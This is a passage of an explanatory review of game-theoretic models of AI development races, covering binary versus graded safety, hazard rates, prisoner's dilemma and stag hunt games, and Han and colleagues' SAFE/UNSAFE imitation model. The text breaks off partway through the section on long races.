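# Strategic models of AI races: dividing systems into safe and unsafe, and moving to graded risk

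## What a race model contains, and where "safe or unsafe" enters it

An AI race model is a simplified description, usually mathematical, of developers who gain by being first and who can trade safety for speed. The developers may be companies, research teams or states. Economists and political scientists build such models to find out when competition drives developers to take risks they would all rather avoid, and what might restrain them. Many of the models classify something as either safe or unsafe. Others represent risk as a level or rate that can vary by degrees.

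Economists have modelled firms racing towards a new technology since the late 1970s. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) say that their model of two AI firms differs from that tradition because the research itself can cause a disaster that hits both firms. In the literature on AI races, a disaster is the bad outcome of the race, and it usually destroys what some or all of the players have at stake.

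Real examples of developers trading safety for speed are easy to find. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe one in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. One crash is little evidence of how often this happens, but the case has most of what a race model needs: rivals, a reward for appearing to be ahead of them, and a precaution that reduces performance.

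### The parts

Every model specifies the players in the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows any number of teams, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, and *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states. These models treat each player as a single decision-maker, so they leave out disagreements within a company, such as those over safety measures.

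A race model specifies what its players can choose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses a level of precaution, and a lower level gives it a better chance of finishing first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from zero up to a maximum speed.

Payoffs are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player, including outcomes where a rival succeeds. Modellers use "enmity" to mean how much worse a developer considers a rival's success than its own. A developer with no enmity does not mind who wins. At the highest level of enmity that Armstrong and colleagues consider, a rival's success is as bad for a developer as a disaster.

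The prize for being first is the most questionable part of a race model. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list where it might come from: patents and secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and an early hold on scarce hardware, data and talent. They also concede that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and wait for the market and regulation to settle. Without a real advantage in being first, developers have little reason to cut corners on safety, so Askell and colleagues present their analysis as one of pessimistic scenarios. A race model also doesn't need a final prize. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, combine a small benefit in every round with a large prize at the end. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final prize, and a firm's profit at each moment rises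 with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

Information is what each player knows about its own capability and everyone else's. Changing only this information can change the result, so Armstrong and colleagues solve their race model under three different assumptions about what the teams know.

The models also differ in whom a disaster harms. In Han and colleagues' basic version, only the careless player suffers, by losing what it has gained. In the other two models, all players share the loss. This gives rivals a common interest in avoiding disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh start from the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that such an interest may lead rivals to restrain each other.

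### Equilibrium and dominant strategy

Two bakeries on the same street must each decide whether to open on Sundays. If both stay closed, each earns 10 a week. If only one opens, it earns 12 and the other earns 6. If both open, they share a few extra customers, pay Sunday wages and earn 8 each.

If a baker's neighbour stays closed, opening earns the baker 12 instead of 10. If the neighbour opens, opening earns the baker 8 instead of 6. Opening is better either way, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. Both bakers therefore open and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had stayed closed. Their choices form an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice, but an equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

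Equilibria can also exist without dominant strategies. Suppose customers resent a baker who opens alone on Sunday, so that baker earns 9 instead of 12. Each baker now does best to stay closed if the other stays closed (10 against 9) and to open if the other opens (8 against 6). Both staying closed and both opening are therefore equilibria, and which one the bakers reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

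Askell and colleagues put this dependence into a formula. Let p be the probability that a company assigns to its rival's cooperating, which in their setting means developing responsibly. Let a be the company's payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. Cooperating is then rational when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

For the second pair of bakeries (a = 10, b = 6, c = 9, d = 8), the condition is p > 2/3, so a baker should stay closed only if more than two-thirds sure that the neighbour will do the same. For the first pair, with c = 12, no value of p satisfies the condition, so opening is the dominant choice. Under this formula, only a rise in trust (p) or a change in one or more of the four payoffs could change a developer's mind within such a game.

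Models that run over time need a stricter test. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an equilibrium requires that neither firm can gain by deviating after any possible history of play, including histories that the equilibrium would never produce. Han and colleagues replace far-sighted players with a population in which strategies spread by imitation, and those with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied.

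### Three places for a binary

A binary abstraction allows only two values, safe or unsafe. It can apply to the action (a developer follows precautions or does not), to the system (it lies below or above some threshold) or to the outcome (disaster or success). A model can be binary for one of these and graded for another, so saying that it "treats safety as binary" is ambiguous.

In Han and colleagues' model, a developer plays either SAFE or UNSAFE in each round. The risk is still graded, because the probability of a setback grows in proportion to the share of rounds played UNSAFE. A developer who ignores precautions half the time therefore runs half the full risk. Askell and colleagues also allow only two actions, but they acknowledge that real companies invest different amounts in safety, and that some may neglect it unintentionally because they fail to foresee the consequences. They add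 that a rival often cannot tell whether a company is keeping to an agreement, so the clear distinction between cooperating and defecting, on which the formula above depends, may not exist.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the outcome is either success or disaster, but safety is graded. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its probability of success if it wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. The model has no partial failures, and no near misses from which the other teams could learn. The outcome is also all-or-nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

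Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold is the clearest example of a binary line between safe and unsafe systems. Developing capability up to and including the threshold carries no disaster risk. Above it, the model grades risk by distance from the threshold, and the risk never falls as that distance grows.

Askell and colleagues also divide systems into two groups, but they count a system as responsibly developed if most people would consider its risks tolerable and the evidence behind the risk estimates is acceptable. They say outright that responsible development "comes in degrees" and that the binary is a convenience. A responsibly developed system still carries a small risk, which somebody has to judge small enough, whereas a safe system in Fudenberg and Koh's sense carries none. Anyone who treats a "tolerable" system as "safe" in that stricter sense will underestimate the total risk, because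 small risks accumulate.

### Risk as a rate

A hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Suppose it is 1 percent a month. The chance of getting through one month is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.886. The chance of a disaster within the year is therefore about 11 percent. It is slightly less than 12 percent because the risk in each later month applies only if no disaster has happened before it. Over ten years, the same monthly rate gives about a 70 percent chance of disaster.

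When the hazard rate changes from moment to moment, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the calculation has the same shape. If λ(s) is the hazard rate at time s, then

probability of no disaster by time t = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds).

The integral adds up the hazard over time, and the exponential converts the total into a chance of survival. A constant rate of 0.01 a month for twelve months gives a total of 0.12 and a survival chance of about 0.887, almost the same as the figure from multiplication above. If the rate doubles to 0.02 after six months, the total is 0.18 and the chance of disaster within the year rises to about 16.5 percent.

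The choice between a single probability and a rate affects what a model can express. Armstrong and colleagues apply the risk at the moment the winner finishes, so the length of the race has no effect on it. With a hazard rate, risk accumulates for as long as a system is in a dangerous state. A firm that stops developing while its systems are above the threshold therefore still faces risk until safety catches up.

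### Why the models are so simple

Part of the reason is that data on the AI race are hard to get. Han and colleagues gave this as a justification for their approach in 2019, along with the Collingridge dilemma, the difficulty of predicting what a technology will do before people have developed and widely adopted it. Such data are still hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 paper includes a version of their model in which each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a time, because what AI firms have internally is often private and ahead of what they have released.

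Modelers also simplify to keep the mathematics solvable. Fudenberg and Koh choose a particular exponential formula for profits so that only the advance of the safety threshold makes one date differ from another. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and draw every team's capability from the same range. In a footnote, they list refinements they left out, including blurred information and a step-by-step process instead of a jump to equilibrium, and they judge the simple model "enough to gain useful insights".

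This judgement is open to question because one of the insights depends on how the race is modelled. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race tends to be more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own, though they made an exception for some cases of low enmity. In the later model presented in *Information Hazards in AI Races*, this finding holds only when the contest is highly decisive, meaning roughly that a lead all but settles who wins. When the contest is less decisive, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer.

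Modellers also leave things out on purpose to isolate one mechanism. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, but use the assumption to study a kind of worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, and point out that firms which also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to slow down. Both simplifications make the models more pessimistic, which is useful to know even if nobody can say by how much.

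### How reviews and agendas sort the literature

Much of the best-known writing on AI races contains no formal model, meaning a set of stated assumptions from which results are derived. In the research agenda *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) places races under international security and defines them by "large gains from relative advantage". Dafoe mostly calls for models rather than supplying them. He asks, for instance, whether races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, and cites a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which the race is most intense when the racers are far apart. He treats the cost of safety as a matter of degree, setting out views that range from 1–10 percent of the cost of developing a system to well over 100 percent.

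Zwetsloot and Dafoe divide risks into accidents, misuse and structure. Races belong under structure, which covers the incentives and pressures that surround a decision. Their example is the Uber crash, which looks like an accident until one asks why the brake was off. They offer no formal model. In *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, Maas (2023) groups abstract models with wargames and historical case studies as "other lenses", separate from the main headings on technology, deployment and governance. Maas estimates that the review captures at best 70 percent of the relevant research.

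Fudenberg and Koh divide the AI race literature into work with formal models and work without them. They put Dafoe's agenda, Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Askell and colleagues, and a 2020 paper by Bostrom and others in the second group. This is a little harsh on Askell and colleagues, who give a payoff table and an exact condition for cooperating. But it is not plainly wrong, because Askell and colleagues leave the payoffs as letters and never derive how far a company would cut its precautions.

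Fudenberg and Koh divide the formal models into static games, in which developers decide only once, and games that unfold over time. Armstrong and colleagues' model is static, as is a 2026 model by de Mesquita and others. In a static game, a developer cannot respond to a rival's restraint with restraint or punish a rival for speeding up, so these models cannot represent the mutual slowing down that Fudenberg and Koh set out to explain.

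## Build or pause: the two-by-two game

In the simplest race model, two developers each choose whether to build a dangerous system or pause. How each developer ranks the four possible outcomes determines which game they are playing. By convention, R is the reward each gets if both pause, and T is the temptation payoff for building while the rival pauses. P is the punishment payoff if both build, and S is the "sucker's payoff" for pausing while the rival builds.

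In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. In a stag hunt, R > T > P > S. The rankings differ only in the order of T and R, but this changes what an agreement has to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, building is dominant, so a developer will build even if it fully trusts its rival to pause. In a stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both developers to pause and also for both to build, and both prefer the equilibrium where they pause. The first pair of Sunday bakeries played a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 12 > 10 > 8 > 6, and the second pair played a stag hunt, with payoffs 10 > 9 > 8 > 6.

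Writers on AI races often start from the prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins a model of the United States and China with a one-shot version in which both states sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already argued that the race is a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt. The philosopher Vaughn Papenhausen works out the arithmetic in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong.

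Papenhausen responds to Hunter Ash, who opposes a pause. Ash points out that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas anyone worried about AI takeover must regard building the system and using it as the same act. A state that doesn't build the system therefore has nothing to retaliate with, so Ash concludes that it has to race unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent.

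Papenhausen replies that building nuclear weapons and using them are different games. Suppose weapons cost 1, and a state that has them alone takes 2 from the other. Then T = 1, R = 0, P = −1 and S = −2, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose both states have weapons and can strike back, though a first strike weakens the other side's retaliation. Papenhausen gives each state 0 if neither strikes, −2 for striking first, −4 if both strike and −5 for holding back while the other strikes. These payoffs form a stag hunt, which Papenhausen thinks the AI race resembles once the risk of disaster is high enough.

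### The switch point

Let q be the chance that the winner's system causes a disaster. Winning with a safe system is worth W, losing to a rival's safe system is worth L, and a disaster is worth D to both sides. If both pause, each gets 0. Papenhausen also assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good (L = −W), that each side has an equal chance of winning if both build, and that only the first system to arrive matters.

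A developer who builds alone wins safely with probability 1 − q and causes a disaster with probability q. If both build, each wins half the time, so W and L cancel and only the risk of disaster remains. With W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, the payoffs are:

| Situation | Payoff | q = 0.05 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build alone (T) | (1 − q)W + qD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build (P) | qD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
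| Pause alone (S) | (1 − q)L + qD | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At q = 0.05, building alone pays 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. This beats the 0 from pausing together, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At q = 0.2, building alone pays 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0, and the game is a stag hunt. T, P and S keep their order at every q below 1, so the type of game depends only on whether T is above or below 0. Building alone is worth more than pausing together when

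(1 − q)W > q|D|, which rearranges to q < W / (W + |D|).

The switch point is therefore q* = W / (W + |D|), which is 1/10 in this example because a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good. If it were 99 times as bad, the switch point would be 1 percent. This ratio is a value judgement that has to come from outside the model. Papenhausen considers 9 conservative, given that a disaster would mean losing control of the future and probably extinction. Ash's 50 percent is the switch point only for someone who thinks a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. One reader of the post suggested that some people might think so, because a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see a long delay as a death sentence.

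A stag hunt still leaves each developer having to guess what the other will do. At q = 0.2, suppose a developer thinks that its rival will pause with probability p. Pausing then has an expected payoff of −2.6(1 − p), and building has one of −1.0p − 1.8(1 − p). Pausing is better when

−2.6(1 − p) > −1.0p − 1.8(1 − p)
p > 0.8(1 − p)
p > 0.8/1.8 ≈ 0.44.

So a developer should pause only if it thinks the rival will pause with a probability of at least 44 percent.

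With L = −W, the required confidence is (1 − q)W / (q|D|). It falls as the risk rises, from 100 percent at the switch point (q = 0.1) to 63 percent at q = 0.15 and 26 percent at q = 0.3. This weakens Papenhausen's conclusion that a 10 percent risk is enough to make an agreement feasible when a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. Mutual pausing is an equilibrium at that point, but any doubt that the rival will pause makes building the better choice. Papenhausen notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both given probabilities of disaster of 10 percent or more, which in this example are at or above the switch point.

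L does not appear in the formula for q*, so Papenhausen correctly infers that the fear of losing, however strong, can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But a stronger fear does make a pause harder to reach, because each developer needs to be more confident that its rival will pause too. At q = 0.2, lowering the value of losing from −1 to −3 raises the confidence needed from 44 to 62 percent.

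### Grace's three races

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made a similar argument four years earlier. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three games. The first is an ordinary arms race, in which a player loses 1 by building and takes 10 from the other by building alone. Building alone therefore yields 9, and building is the dominant strategy. In the second, the "suicide race", everything is destroyed if either player builds. A builder then loses 11 and a player who passes loses 10, so neither has a reason to build, even if the other does.

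The third game, the "safety-or-suicide race", has a 50 percent chance of turning out like the second and otherwise turns out like the first. Its payoffs are the averages of theirs: −1 for building alone, −6 each if both build, and −10 for passing while the other builds. Each player wants to do whatever the other does. But a player needs to be 80 percent sure that the other will pass before passing too, because the 50 percent chance of disaster is only a little above the game's switch point of 45 percent. If the chance of disaster is above 90 percent, passing is dominant. In Papenhausen's game, passing is not dominant at any chance below 100 percent, because building does not in itself reduce a player's payoff.

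Grace uses the suicide race to question how hard coordination would be. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, without a treaty, because almost nobody wants to eat it. If a system would probably kill whoever built it, spreading good information might be most of what is needed to stop people from building it. The argument applies only when the risk is very high and people know it. Grace concedes that few people are so pessimistic, so the third game is more useful.

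Grace also tested the case in which the rival is certain to race. In a spreadsheet model, each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of each player's safety work also benefits the other. An unsafe system has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed and is somewhat more likely than the player to misuse a victory. Putting everything into safety cuts the player's chance of winning from 50 percent to zero, but it is still the player's best choice because it takes the rival halfway to full safety. Grace says that these models "probably aren't very good", and the result depends heavily on the rival being able and willing to use the player's research. Still, it shows that racing is not always the best reply to a rival who races. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace again argues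 that going fast is not clearly good, even for a selfish player.

### A moratorium that leaves the prize open

In Papenhausen's and Grace's small games, nobody wins anything during a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing to develop artificial superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant areas. Each state chooses between racing, with a safety level of 0.85, and a moratorium, with a safety level of 1. If both choose the moratorium, one of them still wins, and does so safely, so this "pause" is closer to careful development than to abandoning the technology.

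Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that safety could vary continuously, but they model two options because they say these better reflect how governments decide. The 15 percent risk they assign to racing is less well supported. They base it on surveys, including one in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Such answers are compatible with 15 percent, but also with many other figures.

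A safe win is worth 1, and a loss of control carries a penalty of C, which can be greater than 1. The winner's advantage, A, runs from 0 to 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − A. The uncertainty parameter σ determines how much the outcome depends on luck. A state's chance of winning follows a logistic curve. It rises with the state's lead in capability and is higher if the state races while the other pauses.

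If two equal states both pause, with A = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to about 0.82, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The payoffs from pausing and racing alone are equal when C is about 1.59. Above that, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses. If racing alone guaranteed victory, as in Papenhausen's game, the threshold would be 2.33.

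The general condition for pausing when the rival pauses is

C ≥ [A / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − w) − 1, where B = (1 − s) / σ.

Here s is the safety level of a state that races, and w is the chance that the state would win if both made the same choice. When the rival races, the condition for pausing is stricter:

C ≥ [sA / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − w) − 1.

Putting numbers into these formulas shows how each parameter moves the equilibria.

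| Setting | Both pausing is an equilibrium when C is at least | It is the only equilibrium when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, A = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, A = 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| More uncertainty, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| One state ahead by 0.2 | 3.56 | 3.56 |

In each of the first three rows, the states play a stag hunt when the variable is between the two values. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Trust". Both states race if the variable is below the lower value ("Preemption"), and each pauses whatever the other does if it is above the higher one ("Safe Harmony").

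In the last row, the leader would probably win without racing, so once C exceeds 1.35 it pauses even if the laggard races. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.56. Values in between produce "Subversion", where the leader holds back and the laggard tries to overtake it. A capability gap therefore means a disaster must be worse before a moratorium becomes possible, but beyond that point the moratorium no longer depends on trust.

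Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations somebody always wins. A higher σ only makes the winner harder to predict and reduces the benefit of racing. A government that thinks everyone might fail can't use the model to decide what to do.

The paper also argues that states increasingly see losing control as highly damaging, citing open letters, polls and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks. These are signs of concern, but they don't measure how a government weighs a disaster against winning, which is what C stands for. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

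### Tan's race at negative expected value

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion from similar ingredients. Two players can deploy artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy is the leader and the other becomes the follower. Let V be the value of a safe system and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

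leader: (1 − q)V − q|D| − I
follower: −q|D|.

The term q|D| appears in both lines because a disaster would hit both players. When a player compares leading with following, the term cancels, and leading is better whenever V > I / (1 − q). The size of the disaster therefore does not affect the decision. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

The leader's payoff is positive only if V exceeds (I + q|D|) / (1 − q), which, unlike the first threshold, depends on the disaster. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If q = 0.2, |D| = 9, V = 1 and I = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.125 and 2.375, so V lies between them. Leading is worth −1.1 and following is worth −1.8, so the player deploys. Doubling |D| to 18 leaves the first threshold unchanged and raises the second to 4.625, so a worse disaster widens the region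 without deterring anyone. Tan's proof of this has a sign error, but the result stands. Firms can also race at negative expected value in models where rivals divide their resources between safety and speed.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a private penalty for unsafe deployment, which does not cancel because it falls on the leader alone. The penalty would have to be 2|D| to match what a planner would choose for both players together. Tan accepts that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin as collateral, but suggests smaller penalties would still help against survivable accidents. The second remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the follower would need about 49 percent of the value of a safe system.

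### Where the disagreement comes from

The expected loss from a disaster also cancels out in Papenhausen's game, as long as the rival builds. At q = 0.2, the payoff is then −1.8 for building and −2.6 for pausing. Both figures include the same expected loss of 1.8 from a disaster, so the difference of 0.8 comes entirely from the chance of winning. Papenhausen and Tan therefore agree that building is the better response to a rival who is certain to build.

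They differ when the rival might not deploy. Tan compares leading with following, both of which require someone to deploy, and omits the case in which neither player does. Under Tan's own payoffs, a player in that case incurs no cost and suffers no disaster, so it gets 0, which is better than −1.1. Throughout the suicide region, a player confident that its rival would wait should therefore wait as well.

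Tan defends the assumption when discussing *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. According to Tan, they model the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival's acceleration is the default. That may well describe the present, but it also fits a stag hunt in which both players are stuck in the worse equilibrium. It doesn't support Tan's stronger claim that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, since in a stag hunt an agreement can work by changing what each side expects of the other.

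Tan comes close to conceding this when discussing monitoring. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, Tan expects a player inside the suicide region to stop racing and work on safety. Tan worries about the endgame, when a laggard sees that the leader is about to deploy and rushes out an unsafe system first. This is a serious objection to any pause that relies on transparency alone, and the one-shot games can't be used to answer it because they have no endgame.

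Tan's model also doesn't include the value of waiting to do more safety research, which Tan leaves to future work. The chance of a safe system rises with research time in the model, but the thresholds compare leading and following at a single moment.

The two models predict different effects from a limited accident, sometimes called a "warning shot". If the accident raised everyone's estimate of q from 0.05 to 0.2, Papenhausen's players would move from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, and a pause would become possible. In Tan's example, the value at which players prefer to lead would rise only from about 0.105 to 0.125. Tan expects warning shots to fail because the winner would still take everything.

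### If the loser's system is dangerous too

Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligence can stop or defeat any later one, so only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Roussel and colleagues make a similar assumption by ending their race when one state succeeds, and they list this as a limitation.

Suppose instead that when both sides build, each system independently has a chance q of causing a disaster. At q = 0.2, both are safe with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the chance of disaster is 0.36 and each side's payoff falls from −1.8 to −3.24. Pausing alone still gives −2.6, so pausing is now better even if the rival builds. The added risk from a second system outweighs the chance of winning. Papenhausen made this point in reply to a reader and called the result a "Harmony" game.

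With these payoffs, the game is a stag hunt only when q is between 1/10 and 1/9, and pausing is dominant above 1/9. If the loser's system is half as likely to cause a disaster, the upper limit of that range rises to 2/9. Papenhausen's assumption thus makes pausing look harder than it would be if late systems were also dangerous.

### If the two sides disagree about the risk

Disagreement about q makes a pause harder to reach. Suppose one developer believes q is 0.05, the other believes it is 0.2, and each knows the other's estimate. The first thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and builds. The second would join a mutual pause, but it knows the first will build, so it builds too, because building gives it −1.8 and pausing alone gives it −2.6. Papenhausen lists several leaders of AI companies who take the risk seriously, but whether a race starts depends on the lowest estimate among the developers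 able to win. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same objective cost of disaster and leave differing beliefs for later work.

Each developer may also think its own system is safer than its rival's. Tan calls the extra motive to build a "saviour premium", equal to |D| multiplied by the difference between the two risks. In Tan's example, a developer puts its own risk at 0.15 and its rival's at 0.25. The premium is then 0.9, which raises the advantage of leading over following from 0.75 to 1.65. The size of the disaster matters again here, but a larger disaster pushes the developer towards deploying. Tan observes that the developers most worried about disaster may therefore be the keenest to race.

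In Papenhausen's game the same beliefs leave the developer in a stag hunt, since building alone has a payoff of −0.5. They raise how confident it must be that its rival will pause, before pausing itself, from 44 to 71 percent. Proof that the rival had paused would make this developer pause too, but not the optimist in the earlier example, who would build whatever the rival did unless it changed its mind about the risk.

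## Han and colleagues: developers who play SAFE or UNSAFE

Han and colleagues model a race of many rounds in which developers play SAFE or UNSAFE in each round and, over time, copy whoever is doing well. In the games above, by contrast, two developers choose once, after working out what the other is likely to do. Han and colleagues ask when careless development spreads and whether a regulator should try to stop it. They conclude that regulation helps when the risk of disaster is moderate and can do harm when the risk is low.

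### The payoffs

A race takes W rounds of development at speed 1. In each round, two developers share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. A developer who plays SAFE pays a cost c and moves at speed 1. One who plays UNSAFE avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed s, finishing in W/s rounds. The first to finish wins a prize B, and developers who finish together split it.

With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, which the team uses in many of its examples, one round pays:

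| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Play SAFE | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Play UNSAFE | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

In a single round, UNSAFE is dominant because it earns 2.4 instead of 1 against a SAFE opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an UNSAFE one. But this is not a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers earn more when both play UNSAFE (2 each) than when both play SAFE (1 each). SAFE can be the better choice only because of the disaster, which hits a developer who always plays UNSAFE with probability p_r and wipes out everything it earned in the race.

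The full model also includes a probability p_fo that others find out about UNSAFE play in a given round, in which case the developer who played UNSAFE earns nothing from that round. The figures above leave this out. Being found out has little effect when the final prize is much larger than the income from the rounds, but it has a large effect in long races.

Developers follow one of three strategies. "Always safe" and "always unsafe" developers make the same move in every round. A "conditionally safe" developer plays SAFE in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move.

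Han and colleagues compare strategies by their average payoff per round over a whole race. If B = 10,000 and W = 100, the averages are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/(2W) + 1 = 51 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + 2.4) = 152.4(1 − p_r) | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + 2) = 77(1 − p_r) |

At p_r = 0.6, the bottom row becomes 61 and 31. A developer facing a safe rival then does better by playing UNSAFE (61) than SAFE (51), but two unsafe developers do worse (31 each) than two safe ones (51 each). The race as a whole is now a prisoner's dilemma, although its individual rounds are not.

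### Selection by imitation

Evolutionary game theory began as a way to explain animal contests. Han and colleagues use it to simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. From time to time a developer with average payoff f looks at another with payoff g, and adopts its strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(g − f))).

The parameter β sets how strongly payoffs guide copying. If the two payoffs are equal, the developer copies the other's strategy half the time. If β = 0.1 and the other developer's payoff is higher by 10, it does so 73 percent of the time.

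Very rarely, a developer tries a strategy at random. The new strategy usually disappears, but sometimes others copy it until the whole population plays the same way. The team uses the probabilities of these takeovers to calculate the share of time the population spends with everyone playing each strategy.

When populations are large and there are only two strategies, safe newcomers are more likely to take over an unsafe population than the reverse if "always safe" earns more than the unsafe strategy against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Game theorists then call "always safe" risk-dominant.

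### Three zones

Suppose the race is short, so that the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than b. The small terms in the payoffs then drop out. A population in which everyone is safe earns more than one in which everyone is unsafe when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W)
p_r > 1 − 1/s.

For safety to spread by imitation, it has to do better against the even mix of rivals:

B/(2W) + 0 > (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sB/(2W))
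1 > 3s(1 − p_r)
p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 comes from adding up the prizes each type of developer wins against the two types of rival. An unsafe developer wins a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one, for a total of 1.5. A safe developer wins half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 0.5, which is a third as much.

With s = 1.5, the two risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, in what the team calls the innovation zone, developers play UNSAFE and are better off for it. Above 0.78, in the compliance zone, the risk is high enough for SAFE to spread on its own. In the dilemma zone between the thresholds, developers would earn more if they all played SAFE, but imitation leads them to play UNSAFE.

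A rule that makes developers play SAFE raises their average payoff in the dilemma zone, changes nothing in the compliance zone, and lowers the payoff in the innovation zone by slowing down work whose risks are worth taking. A regulator therefore has to know both the risk of disaster and how much speed developers gain by ignoring it, but may know neither early in a technology's life.

Conditionally safe developers do not change the thresholds in a short race, because playing SAFE once puts them behind an unsafe rival, and matching its speed afterwards is not enough to win the prize. More competitors raise the upper threshold, which is 1 − 1/(N × H × s) for N developers, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With five developers it is 0.94, while the lower threshold stays at 0.33, so the dilemma covers most of the range.

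The dilemma zone contains both games from the previous section. "Always unsafe" is dominant only when s(1 − p_r) is greater than 1/2, which here means a risk below 0.67. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma at risks from 0.33 to 0.67 and a stag hunt from 0.67 to 0.78. In the stag hunt, imitation tends to lead to the worse equilibrium, but developers who trusted each other could stay safe without any change in their payoffs.

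The innovation zone depends on Han and colleagues' choice to average payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones but finish in two-thirds of the time, so at low risk they earn more per round. Averaging this way makes sense if a developer can start another race straight away, or if society gains a lot from having the technology sooner. If only the total mattered, unsafe developers would collect (1 − p_r) × B/2 each and safe ones B/2, so safety would be better for the group at almost any risk above zero. The dilemma zone would then run from about 0 to 0.67, and the case against regulating low-risk races would mostly disappear.

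### Long races

Now suppose the race takes a million rounds. The prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers earn nearly all their income from the market benefit b, and the speed advantage no longer affects whether an all-safe or an all-unsafe group earns more. Without detection, all-safe developers earn 1 per round and all-unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p_r), so the group does better playing safe when the risk p_r is above 0.5.

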